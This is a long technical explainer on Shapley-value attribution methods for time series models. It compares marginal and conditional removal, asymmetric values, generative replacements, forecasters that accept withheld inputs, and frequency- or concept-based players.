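With marginal removal, the latest value gets 1 and the previous value gets 0. With conditional removal, the latest value adds 1 if it enters first and 0.1 if it enters second, for an average of 0.55. The previous value adds 0.9 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, for an average of 0.45. The previous value gets almost half the credit because it helps predict the latest value, even though the forecaster never uses it.

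This is consistent with the dummy property, which concerns the payoff rather than the model, because the previous value changes the conditional payoff from 0 to 0.9 when it enters first.

### The case for marginal removal

The dispute began with the original SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined the payoff with conditional removal but approximated it with marginal removal, which was easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal removal is the right definition, and that attempts to improve on the approximation made SHAP worse.

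Their argument is about cause and effect. Yesterday's temperature and today's are related in the world, but the forecaster is a program that receives them as two numbers, and anyone can change one without changing the other. An explanation of the program should describe how its output responds to such a change. Setting some inputs to chosen values breaks their connection with the remaining inputs, which keep their usual distribution. The average output then equals the marginal payoff. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of what causes what outside the program.

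An engineer relying on the attribution of 0.45 might waste time on the data feed for the previous reading, even though its failure wouldn't change the repeat-the-latest forecast. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in fairness audits, a protected characteristic could get a large attribution in a model that doesn't use it. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available variables, and conditional removal also gave attributions to the other seven.

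Conditional attributions also depend on which unused inputs the explainer includes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explained a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index. When they added body mass index as a player, it received credit and the other variables received less. The same would happen if we extended the repeat-the-latest forecaster's window to include an older reading. Suppose this reading also equals 1, has a correlation of 0.81 with the latest, and adds no information about the latest once we know the reading between them. The credit, from latest to oldest, becomes 0.415, 0.315 and 0.27. The latest value loses a quarter of its credit, although the model and the forecast have not changed.

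The experiments supporting marginal removal are less convincing than the argument for it. Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional attributions for linear models with the values they took as correct, using simulated data and phone sensor data, and found much smaller errors for marginal removal. But they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional values are from marginal ones, but they don't show which are correct.

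Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they set the features with the highest attributions to their averages, one after another, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much more when they ranked features by marginal attributions. Like marginal removal, this test changes some inputs without adjusting the others, so it favours that method. But it is close to what a rejected applicant wants to know, at least if they can change one thing without changing the rest.

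### The case for conditional removal

The main objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that training does not constrain a neural network's output on such inputs, so an explanation that averages in those outputs is unreliable.

One demonstration of the problem used a detector of unusual data points. Each point had 20 features, which were all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features showed the opposite value from the rest. The detector found all of these points, and a good explanation of each should give the largest attributions to those five features. Marginal removal failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two thirds when there was more.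 Conditional removal failed far less often. As in the alarm example, marginal removal failed because it mixed readings from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers. Time series should be especially prone to this problem, because successive readings of a slowly changing quantity also measure nearly the same value.

Attributions from marginal removal accurately describe how the detector reacts to those mixtures. But a user wants to know why the detector flagged this particular point, and knowing how it reacts to combinations that never occur is of little help.

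The second objection is that marginal removal can give different explanations for models that behave identically in use. If neighbouring readings were always equal, a forecaster that repeats the latest value would make the same predictions as one that repeats the previous value. Marginal removal would still give all the credit to the latest value in the first model and to the previous value in the second. Conditional removal would split the credit equally among the readings in both models.

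A developer could exploit this to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending directly on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people and its conditional attributions hardly changed, but its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero.

However, a conditional attribution for sex doesn't prove that the network has inferred people's sex from other information. The attribution would also be above zero for a model that used only working hours, if men and women worked different hours on average. Either method can therefore mislead an auditor, because marginal removal can miss an indirect dependence on sex and conditional removal can't distinguish that dependence from an ordinary correlation.

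Conditional attributions are a good measure of how much information each input provides. Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten yes-or-no answers about drug use, to predict an eleventh answer. They calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average, and the results agreed with the conditional attributions for a single model that used all ten answers.

### Explaining the model or the data

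Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal removal is "true to the model" and conditional removal is "true to the data". They consider marginal removal better for most explanations, because the usual aim is to explain the model. To show where conditional removal is useful, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional attributions identified more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did, because they spread the credit across each group.

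Even there, marginal removal gave results about as good as conditional removal when applied to a different type of linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop.

I find this distinction more useful than either side's claim to have the only correct definition. Marginal removal suits checking which lags a forecaster uses, and conditional removal suits deciding which readings are worth collecting. Computing both can also help, because a reading with a large conditional attribution and a marginal one near zero carries information that the forecaster gets from other inputs or doesn't use.

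*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise. It multiplies the model's output for each perturbed input by the probability density of that input, so unlikely combinations have little effect. But in the repeat-the-latest example with a background of 0, the previous value would still get about 44% of the total, because the density depends on it. The attributions also no longer add up to a difference between two forecasts, which makes them harder to interpret.

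Another way to reduce the conflict is to choose players that depend less on each other. If each player is a long segment, most closely related readings are kept or removed together, and problems arise mainly at the boundaries between segments.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis of nine forecasters with other removal rules and found little change in the timing profiles. Replacing the training averages with sampled values moved the centre of a profile by at most 1.4 time steps. Conditional removal, using a Gaussian model of each feature over time, moved it by about one step or less for eight forecasters and by three steps for the ninth, an LSTM that predicts exchange rates. But most of these profiles were nearly flat, and the centre of a flat profile stays close to the middle even if the attributions of individual readings change a lot. The results also don't show that explanations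 of single forecasts are equally stable.

### Letting earlier steps enter first

In half of the orders behind an ordinary Shapley value, today's reading enters before yesterday's. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(players up to and including i) − v(players before i) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π, and w(π) is the probability assigned to each. Equal probabilities give the ordinary Shapley value. For a time series, we can give all the probability to the order from oldest to newest.

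In the repeat-the-latest example with conditional removal, the previous value then always enters first and raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.9. The latest value adds the remaining 0.1. The previous value therefore gets a credit of 0.9 instead of 0.45, and the latest value gets 0.1 instead of 0.55.

This gives up symmetry, because two readings that contribute equally can get different attributions depending on which came first. Efficiency, additivity and the dummy property still hold.

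Each attribution measures how much a reading added to what we already knew from earlier ones. The latest value gets only 0.1 because a reading of 1 was nearly what we expected. If the previous value had been −1, it would have received −0.9 and the latest value +1.9, reflecting how surprising the change was. This could help a hospital that monitors a patient continuously and wants to know when the risk estimate changed. But it's a poor way to find out which inputs the forecaster uses, since 90% of the credit in the original example goes to an input it doesn't use.

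The method also needs far fewer coalitions. With 24 time steps as players, it calculates 25 payoffs instead of about 17 million. Only the later readings are ever missing, so filling them in is an ordinary forecasting problem.

The attributions depend on the removal rule as much as on the order in which steps are restored. Time Consistent SHAP also restores the past from oldest to newest, but it replaces removed steps with a fixed background, so later steps get the credit for joint effects. With conditional removal, earlier steps can gain credit because they help predict later ones.

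Frye, Rowat and Feige tested their method on one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. An LSTM classified with 98.3% accuracy whether the patient was having a seizure. The asymmetric values fell to about a hundredth of their initial size after 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. The first seventh of a second therefore seems to contain nearly all the information the model needs.

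They checked this by training a separate classifier for each time step, using only the readings up to that point. The accuracy of these classifiers closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. This is good evidence that the values measure what each reading adds to the earlier ones.

The contrast with ordinary Shapley values is harder to interpret because Frye, Rowat and Feige used marginal removal for the ordinary values and conditional removal for the asymmetric ones, so some of the difference may come from the removal rule. The result also doesn't mean that the start of a recording is special. Each recording is an arbitrary second from a longer period of brain activity, so the last 25 steps would probably do just as well if they entered first.

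Frye, Rowat and Feige designed asymmetric Shapley values to include knowledge about causes, and they warn that incorrect assumptions would defeat that purpose. Time order rules out a later reading causing an earlier one, but it doesn't show that the earlier reading caused the later one. For example, a cold front can lower the temperature in one town and then in the next, without the first drop causing the second.

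### Generating realistic replacements

For conditional removal, the explainer must estimate what the missing readings could have been for every coalition it uses. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditional values as the standard definition, but notes that the distribution they depend on is usually unknown. The attributions depend on how good the estimate is. For the repeat-the-latest forecaster, the previous value's share is half the correlation, so estimating the correlation as 0.5 instead of 0.9 would reduce that share from 0.45 to 0.25.

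The simplest method is to use past data that match the remaining readings. With continuous measurements, there may be no exact match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first reading to enter then identifies the whole window and gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every reading the same attribution, whatever the model does. For the Jena window, each of the 336 cells would get 1/336 of the total. Accepting approximate matches avoids this, but they found that the attributions change with how close a match has to be, and there is no obvious right setting.

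Researchers have therefore turned to generative models. Frye and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short description and reconstructs the data from it. A second encoder learns to produce these descriptions from incomplete data, and the reconstruction fills the gaps. *MotionBench-XAI* tests a generator of this kind and another based on flow matching, which learns to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. It cautions that such replacements, though closer to real data, are still imperfect.

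Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, look promising for filling in the removed part. They did best at filling gaps in *GenTS* (2026), a benchmark of generative time series models, but the benchmark removed only 20% of the values from windows of 24 steps. A Shapley explainer that restores cells in random order has half of them missing on average, and nearly all of them missing at the start of each order. The benchmark didn't test how realistic the filled-in windows would be with that much missing.

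Diffusion models can also reintroduce jumps. According to *Boundary-enhanced time series data imputation with long-term dependency diffusion models* (2025), the generated points are still noisy early in the process while the known points around them are not, so the two don't match at the boundary. To fix this, the paper mixes in predictions from a simple autoregressive model at first and reduces their weight as the generated values improve.

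Methods outside the Shapley family face the same problem. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, train one network to select the important parts of a series and another to build a realistic series around them. They penalise the second network when its series differ from the real data.

Generating replacement values takes more computation than using a fixed background. If an explainer averages over 50 generated versions of each incomplete window, a single pass through the Jena cells needs about 16,800 generated windows and as many model queries, compared with 337 queries for a fixed background. The exact version of *GRAIL*, which regenerates whole regions of a signal, is about 1,000 times slower than its approximate version.

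Frye and colleagues also tried an approach that doesn't generate any data. They trained a second network to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs, with a special value marking the gaps. The best possible prediction in this task is the conditional payoff. On the drug-use data, where they could calculate the lowest achievable error (0.0436), this network's error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0634 for marginal removal. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder. However, each new model needs its own second network, while a generator can be reused for any model trained on the same data.

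## Can a forecaster predict with part of its input withheld?

Most models accept only complete windows, so explainers need replacement values for absent players. Some forecasters can also predict from an incomplete window, so the explainer can withhold the absent players and use the resulting forecast as the payoff. This takes one query per coalition instead of one per sampled replacement, which makes it practical to evaluate every coalition when there are few groups.

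A developer can get such a forecaster by training it on incomplete windows, or by using a foundation model that already accepts them.

### Training with gaps

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, took the first route. Their model, SHAPformer, reads a week of hourly electricity demand, or load, and forecasts the following week. It also uses covariates, other variables that help with the forecast, such as temperature or the day of the week. Each past day of load and each covariate is a player. With seven days and six covariates, there are 13 players and 8,192 coalitions.

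SHAPformer is a transformer, so it combines information from different time steps through a mechanism called attention. For each time step, it calculates a score aᵢ for every step it might draw on, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average. The weights are

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

SHAPformer withholds a day by setting the scores of that day's 24 hours to minus infinity. Their weights become exactly zero, so nothing from that day reaches the rest of the network. The remaining weights grow so that they add up to 1. If three days had a weight of a third each, withholding one would leave the other two with a half each. SHAPformer withholds covariates in a similar way.

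We could block attention in an ordinary transformer too, but its forecasts might then be arbitrary because it was not trained on incomplete inputs. SHAPformer's training therefore omits each day and each covariate from any given example with 50% probability. With 13 players, only about one training example in 8,192 is complete.

This reduced accuracy only slightly. On load data from TransnetBW, a grid operator in south-west Germany, SHAPformer's root mean squared error was 265.9 MW, compared with 263.1 MW for an ordinary transformer. The difference is well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of more than 9 MW for both models. However, SHAPformer took about 13 times as long to train.

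SHAPformer took 0.60 seconds per explanation, while the permutation method took 484 seconds to explain the ordinary transformer. The permutation method restores 2,184 single values in random order and fills in the rest from training data, which takes about 4.4 million model calls. Most of SHAPformer's advantage comes from grouping. When Hertel and colleagues used the same 13 groups with sampled replacements, an explanation took 3.54 seconds, so withholding the data made explanations only about six times faster still. On an artificial dataset with 14 groups, SHAPformer was slower than the grouped replacement method (21.9 seconds against 7.8), although it evaluated every coalition while the other method sampled ten orders.

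SHAPformer's attributions are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that divides the payoff in two stages. The first stage treats the week of past load as one player alongside the covariates. The second divides the past load's share among the seven days. For example, if a score is the product of three inputs (the load on each of two days and a holiday indicator), each equal to 1 with a reference value of 0, ordinary Shapley values give each input a third of the score, while Owen values give the holiday indicator half and each day's load a quarter.

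### A test with known answers

To check the explanations, Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial two-week series from rules they had written. The load followed a daily cycle, which was weaker at weekends and on holidays. The month shifted it slightly, another covariate scaled it up or down, and two covariates were pure noise. The researchers used the Shapley values of the rules as the correct attributions. For each absent input, they averaged over 1,000 random values consistent with the inputs still present.

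SHAPformer's average attributions were close to the correct ones, and it gave almost no credit to the noise. The main exception was the month, whose effect it underestimated. Hertel and colleagues suggest this is because the effect is small and comparable to the random noise in the data. The training may also have contributed. Any single past day already reflects the month's shift, so the model needs the month itself only when all seven days are withheld. Only about one training example in 128 withholds all seven, but forecasts made without those days determine most of the month's attribution.

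The replacement methods, applied to the ordinary transformer, gave values further from the correct ones, especially for past load, hour and day of the week. This doesn't prove that they explained the transformer badly, because the correct values in this test describe the data. Those values also account for which inputs carry information about others, which favours conditional removal, whereas the permutation method uses marginal removal. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn patterns other than those in the rules, and that a faithful explanation of it would then differ from the test's correct values.

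The same problem affects the comparison on real data. SHAPformer's explanations gave the most credit to past load. The ordinary transformer's explanations emphasised the hour and the day of the week and gave much less credit to past load. Hertel and colleagues conclude that the two models learned to rely on different inputs despite their similar accuracy. The difference could also come from the removal rule, which changed along with the model. Explaining SHAPformer with sampled replacements as well would separate the two causes.

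### True to the model and the data?

Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer avoids the choice between being true to the model and true to the data, because its explanations are both. There is something to this. Training with squared error rewards the best average forecast from whatever is present, so for a perfectly trained model the payoff is

v(S) = E[ Y | X_S = x_S ]

where Y is the future value. This is the conditional payoff of an ideal forecaster, and here it's also what the network really returns when the other inputs are missing.

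It therefore divides credit as conditional removal does. If each reading is on average 0.9 times the one before, and the latest two are equal, the previous reading gets 45% of the credit, as in the repeat-the-latest example, even though removing it wouldn't change the forecast when the latest reading is present. The attributions accurately describe the model's behaviour across all possible subsets of the input, but they don't show which readings affect the forecast when the window is complete.

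Withholding a value also differs from setting it to a default. In one December week, the holiday covariate had a positive attribution on ordinary weekdays. Without holiday information, SHAPformer seems to forecast a low load in December, and adding that a day is not a holiday raises the forecast. If the background had been "no holiday", the attribution on those days would have been zero.

### Foundation models

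A time series foundation model is a large forecaster pretrained on many series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. It has to handle histories of different lengths, with different gaps and covariates. *Chronos-2*, by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), describes an Amazon model that reads up to 8,192 past time steps. The model fills missing values with zeros and uses a second input, called a mask, to distinguish them from real zeros.

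*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) used this flexibility to explain Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as a table with one row per time step and fills in the missing entries for the future. Both models forecast TransnetBW's load for the next 24 hours.

The players were four periods of past load and three covariates: temperature, sunlight, and an indicator for Sundays and public holidays. Seven players form 128 coalitions. The researchers withheld each part as follows:

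| What is absent | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest load | Shorten the history | Shorten the history |
| More recent load | Mark the values as missing | Delete the rows |
| A covariate | Remove it from the input | Remove it from the input |
| Everything | Use the mean load of the past 48 weeks | Use the mean load of the past year |

Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, neither of which was trained on this grid's data, had mean absolute errors of 156.2 MW and 163.2 MW. A transformer trained on almost nine years of the grid's data did slightly better, at 150.2 MW, but one trained on a single year had an error of 213.4 MW. All these models used the actual weather instead of a forecast, so their errors would be larger in daily operation.

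An explanation took 5.12 seconds for Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds for TabPFN-TS. Averaged over a year of forecasts, the attributions had these shares, ignoring their signs:

| Player | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than 4 weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load 2 to 4 weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load 2 to 7 days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Holiday | 4.5% | 6.5% |
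| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Past load accounts for 89% of the total for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS. The last day's share is large, almost equal to that of the much longer oldest period, and Hertel and colleagues take this as a sign that recent data are important. Another explanation is that the four periods contain much of the same information. Suppose the mean load is 6,400 MW and the forecast for 3 a.m. is 5,200 MW. If any one period is enough to reproduce the usual dip at night, the first one added gets the full −1,200 MW, and averaging over all orders gives each period −300 MW. Equal shares could therefore come from a model that needs only one of the four periods. Chronos-2's accuracy did level off at about 16 weeks of history.

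The covariates' small shares are also easy to misread. They add up to only 11% for Chronos-2, but its error rises from 156.2 to 214.0 MW without them. The covariates matter most on days when the weather changes or a holiday is near, and a correction that is small compared with the whole daily cycle can still prevent a large error.

In this part of Germany, 6 January is a public holiday, and the holiday covariate correctly lowered Chronos-2's forecast for that day. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, the covariate raised the forecast, but the previous day's low load lowered it, and the result was too low. The load on 7 January, a normal working day, then strongly influenced the forecast for 8 January, which was more accurate. These attributions would show an operator that the holiday covariate moved the 7 January forecast in the right direction, but not far enough.

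The attributions also show that the holiday covariate had a clear effect on TabPFN-TS's forecasts for Sundays and Mondays, but little effect on Chronos-2's. Chronos-2 apparently gets the weekly pattern from past load, while TabPFN-TS relies more on the holiday covariate.

### How the calendar enters the model

Calendar information can enter a model in many forms, such as numbers for the hour and weekday or the average load for that hour and type of day. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (October 2026), Kreusel and colleagues compared seven of these encodings on nine hourly datasets covering electricity, traffic, public transport, bike rental and water use. They also extended the withholding method to two more foundation models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.

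They calculated attributions for two encodings based on past averages. The first uses one covariate, the average for each hour and weekday, with holidays treated as an eighth weekday. With the four past periods, this makes five players and 32 coalitions. The second uses two covariates, the average for each hour and weekday and the average for each hour and holiday status, which makes six players and 64 coalitions.

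Across the four models, the calendar covariates received 20–34% of the total attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days. This makes sense because a model can infer the weekly pattern from past values but can't easily infer that tomorrow is a holiday. But a larger share didn't necessarily mean a better forecast. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 relied more on these covariates than Chronos-2 did, and it was less accurate with them than without.

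The attributions were most useful for diagnosing TiRex-2. With the single covariate, its scaled error on holidays was 1.26, where 1 is the typical error of repeating last week's value. With the two separate covariates, it was 2.10, almost as high as the 2.16 without calendar information. For a holiday in the Madrid traffic data, the other three models gave more weight to the holiday covariate than to the weekday one and lowered their forecasts. In TiRex-2, the effects of the two covariates nearly cancelled out, and the forecast was too high.

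A small attribution may also mean that the model is bad at using a covariate. Kreusel and colleagues tested this by supplying the true future values as a covariate. TabPFN-TS-3, a newer version of TabPFN-TS, reproduced them almost perfectly, with a scaled error of 0.03. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, given the same covariate, still had errors of about 0.30.

The calendar and history inputs overlap because the calendar encodings contain averages of past values. Kreusel and colleagues didn't recalculate these averages when they withheld the past values, so some of the history remained available through the calendar covariates. They did this deliberately, to find out how much each model relies on the averages it receives. The covariates' 20–34% share therefore includes information that came from the past series.

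### In what sense are the values exact?

Hertel and colleagues describe their values as exact. They evaluate all 128 coalitions, so there is no sampling error, and a second run of the same model should give the same attributions. This is an advantage over TimeSHAP on long histories, where the variation between runs could be as large as the attributions. But the values are exact only for these seven groups, and dividing the past into different periods would create a different game.

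These Shapley values are also exact only for the chosen removal rule. Withholding data gives one set of correct values, and each background in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives its own.

Withholding data still requires a reference, because a foundation model can't forecast from nothing. The calendar study assigns the mean of the full history to every coalition without past values, whichever covariates are present. A covariate therefore has no effect when it enters before all four past periods, which happens in one order out of five. If the reference were 400 units lower, the attributions of the four periods would each rise by 100 and those of the covariates wouldn't change, but the covariates' percentage share would, because the total would be different. Since the mean is the same for every hour of the day, the past values also receive the attribution for the whole daily cycle.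 Using the usual value for each hour as the reference would typically leave much less of the forecast to attribute to them.

Forecasts from incomplete input can be poor. With only a week of history, TabPFN-TS had an error of 549 MW, while repeating the last day of the same type gave an error of 326 MW. Several of the 128 coalitions contain a week of past load or less. Their payoffs are the model's actual outputs, so the calculation is correct, but the attributions partly reflect how the model fails when it has too little data.

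Chronos-2 seems to handle gaps better. In *t₀*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the history in 12 forecasting tasks. Chronos-2's error rose by 11% when they removed half of the history in continuous blocks, and by 22% when they removed three quarters. The error of TiRex, the predecessor of TiRex-2, rose by 17% and 36%. Some increase is unavoidable because the model has less information. But *TS-ICL* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports that its forecasts from incomplete histories were more accurate than those of Chronos-2 at every level of missing data, so Chronos-2 probably doesn't use all the information that remains.

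Forecasting models are more likely to have been trained on some kinds of gap than others. TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 were both trained on data with continuous stretches missing. *Zeus* (2026) found that several other foundation models, trained to fill in whole blocks, did much worse than specialised models when single points were missing. This is a reason to withhold long periods rather than scattered readings. Withholding the most recent load may be less of a problem than it appears, at least for Chronos-2, which uses the same mask for missing values as for the future values it has to predict. If the last four weeks are missing, forecasting tomorrow is much like forecasting 29 days ahead.

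This would be easy to check for a particular application. The explainer already produces a forecast for every coalition, so once the actual values are known, a user could calculate each coalition's average error over a year. If a coalition's forecasts are less accurate than a simple baseline, attributions that depend heavily on them deserve less trust.

A model that accepts missing values may still fill them in rather than ignore them. TimesFM-3 normally fills gaps with zeros or interpolated values, which Kreusel and colleagues found would leak withheld information. They had to mark the gaps in the model's internal mask instead, which may not be possible for a user who can only send inputs and receive forecasts.

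SHAPformer has a more basic limitation, because it requires training a new model. If a company already uses a forecaster that it can't retrain, SHAPformer's attributions explain a different model, even if the two are equally accurate. A company that can choose its forecaster could avoid this mismatch by using SHAPformer for the forecasts too. A foundation model that accepts gaps in its input also avoids it, because the explainer queries the same network that makes the forecasts.

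## What if the relevant pattern does not sit at particular time points?

The methods described so far divide credit among variables, stretches of time, or combinations of the two. Even the learned shapes that Huang and colleagues use as players occupy particular stretches. But a model may respond to a property of the whole series, such as how much it fluctuates, how fast it oscillates or whether it is rising. Every time step then contributes a little, and a map of attributions over time doesn't show which property the model responds to.

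Suppose a model measures how much a series fluctuates around zero by averaging the squared readings, and the background is 0. Each reading's Shapley value is its square divided by the number of readings, because it adds that amount no matter which others are present. If 100 readings alternate between 1 and −1, each gets 0.01 and the map is flat. If the readings follow a smooth wave, the map peaks at every crest and trough, even though the model treats all time steps alike.

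Suppose another model filters out everything except waves with one cycle per second before it averages the squares. For a pure wave at that frequency, the readings get exactly the same Shapley values as in the fluctuation model. A wave with four cycles per second would score just as high in the fluctuation model but zero in the filtering model, and the maps don't show this difference.

Trends cause a similar problem. If a model returns the slope of the best-fitting straight line, the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with a background of 3 get attributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. These correctly add up to the slope of 1, but a reader might think something happened at the beginning and the end.

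Schröder and colleagues (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested explainers on simulated series whose class depended either on a short shape or on the frequency, timing or size of a wave. A convolutional network classified at least 96% of the wave series correctly, so it had learned the relevant property, but the attribution maps from KernelSHAP and three other explainers were hard to interpret. They suggest that a single highlighted stretch probably indicates a local shape, while a map without a clear pattern is a reason to try another kind of explanation. Sampling noise can also scatter attributions, so it's worth increasing the number of coalitions before switching.

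### Rewriting the series

The remedy is to transform the series into another representation and use the parts of that representation as players. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) shows that this works with any reversible transformation. The explainer transforms the series, replaces the absent parts, reverses the transformation and queries the model with the result. The model doesn't need retraining because it still receives an ordinary series.

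The Fourier transform, for example, writes a series as a sum of waves. Suppose a series combines a one-cycle wave and a four-cycle wave of equal size, and the background is zero. When the players are frequencies, each wave gets half the credit in the fluctuation model, but the one-cycle wave gets all of it in the filtering model.

Rezaei and Liu explained a model of engine-sensor recordings (the FordA dataset) over both time and frequency. The attribution map over time was cluttered, while only a few frequencies had large attributions. They prefer the sparser explanation because it is easier to read. However, a short list of frequencies may describe the recording more than the model, because if the background is zero, a frequency missing from the series gets zero attribution whatever the model does.

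Another proposal is to use the changes between consecutive readings as players. Removing a change keeps the series flat at that point, which represents "nothing happened" in a movement recording more naturally than a drop to zero does. But it also shifts every later reading, so the effect of removing one change isn't confined to one moment.

Frequencies are most helpful when the user already thinks in terms of frequency. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) explains a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a recording where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the important frequencies were the heart rate and twice the heart rate. In another, where the error was 27 beats per minute, the important frequencies were unrelated to the heart. The paper used integrated gradients, which requires access to the model's gradients, but a Shapley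 explainer could use the same frequencies as players to explain a black-box model.

### timeXplain

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) combines KernelSHAP with three mappings, which are rules for turning a coalition into a series that the model can take as input.

The time slice mapping divides the series into segments of nearly equal length. It replaces absent segments with zeros, averages, noise or the corresponding segment from another series.

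In the frequency band mapping, each player is a range of frequencies. The bands are narrow at low frequencies, which usually carry more information, and wider at high ones. An explainer can remove a band with a filter or replace it with the same band from another series. Swapping always keeps the original average level, so it can't show whether that level matters.

The statistics mapping can attribute a prediction to a series' overall level or spread, because its two players are the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a series has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the replacement values are 6 and 1. A reading of 14, which is two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 10 if the mean is absent, 12 if the standard deviation is absent, and 8 if both are. Exact Shapley values require only four coalitions, but the attributions contain no information about time.

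When we choose a mapping, we assume that the model relies on the kind of feature that the mapping removes. If we apply time slices to a model that relies on frequencies, removing a spike also changes the frequencies, so the spike gets credit for an indirect effect. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that users may need to know how the model works to choose a mapping. That is hard with a black-box model, though comparing results from several mappings may help.

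They used the time slice and frequency band mappings to compare eight classifiers on 33 datasets, with five series from each. One slow classifier, the elastic ensemble, ran on only ten of the datasets. For each series, they calculated the correlation between every pair of classifiers' attributions.

With time slices, most median correlations were below 0.40. One of the highest, 0.56, was between two forests of decision trees, one using time intervals and the other using frequencies. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this surprising, but the frequency-based forest also takes its features from intervals, which may explain part of the similarity. The elastic ensemble, which compares whole series using distance measures, had a correlation of 0.50 with a deep neural network.

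With frequency bands, the correlations were much higher, up to 0.82, but the classifiers may still work differently. Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that most of the useful information in these datasets is at low frequencies, in which case any accurate classifier would rely most on those bands. Repeating the explanations for the same classifier would have helped show how high a correlation to expect when only the sampling differs.

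### Keeping track of when

A frequency band covers the whole series, so its attribution doesn't show when the frequency mattered. This is a serious limitation if, for example, a machine starts to vibrate halfway through a recording. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes the same limitation in FLEXtime, a recent explainer that selects frequency bands but doesn't use Shapley values.

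One solution is to divide the series into short windows and make each frequency in each window a player. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) compares these time-frequency players with segments of 16 time steps. The time-frequency players gave more faithful explanations on average for every perturbation method except KernelSHAP. A window of 16 steps contains nine frequencies, so KernelSHAP may have had too few samples for the larger number of players.

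### Concepts as players

Most people would describe a series as rising, noisy or unusually high rather than list its frequencies. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, turn six such concepts into players by writing a series as

series = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency)

The method extracts the parts from left to right. It fits a straight line for the trend, then takes the average level of what remains as the bias and the largest remaining fluctuation as the scale. A filter then extracts the slow changes as the low-frequency part. The variance describes how the size of the rapid fluctuations changes over time, and the high-frequency part is what is left. The method has no separate concept for seasonality, so a repeating cycle would fall into the low- or high-frequency part, depending on the filter.

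To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces it with the same concept from a training series and puts the parts back together. Six players form 64 coalitions, and Jutte and colleagues evaluated all of them with 100 training series as the background, which takes up to 6,400 queries.

C-SHAP has been tested on two recurrent networks. One used three seconds of data from a sensor above the knee to classify whether a person was standing, walking, sitting or lying, with about 76% accuracy. Bias and scale had the largest attributions, which is plausible because bias, the average level, reflects the angle of the leg, and scale reflects how much it moves. The other network predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines from 100 cycles of pressure readings. Trend had the largest attribution, whereas KernelSHAP with single readings as players spread the attribution along the series.

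The case studies show only that the explanations are plausible, since neither has known correct attributions and Jutte and colleagues didn't test whether users understood the explanations. They also show how much the attributions depend on the components used to describe the series. For one movement recording, scale received the most credit among the six concepts. With a wavelet decomposition, which splits a series into a smooth part and several levels of detail, the smooth part received the most credit and the rapid oscillation received little. Jutte and colleagues explain that the wavelets spread the size of the fluctuations over several components, so no single component represents it.

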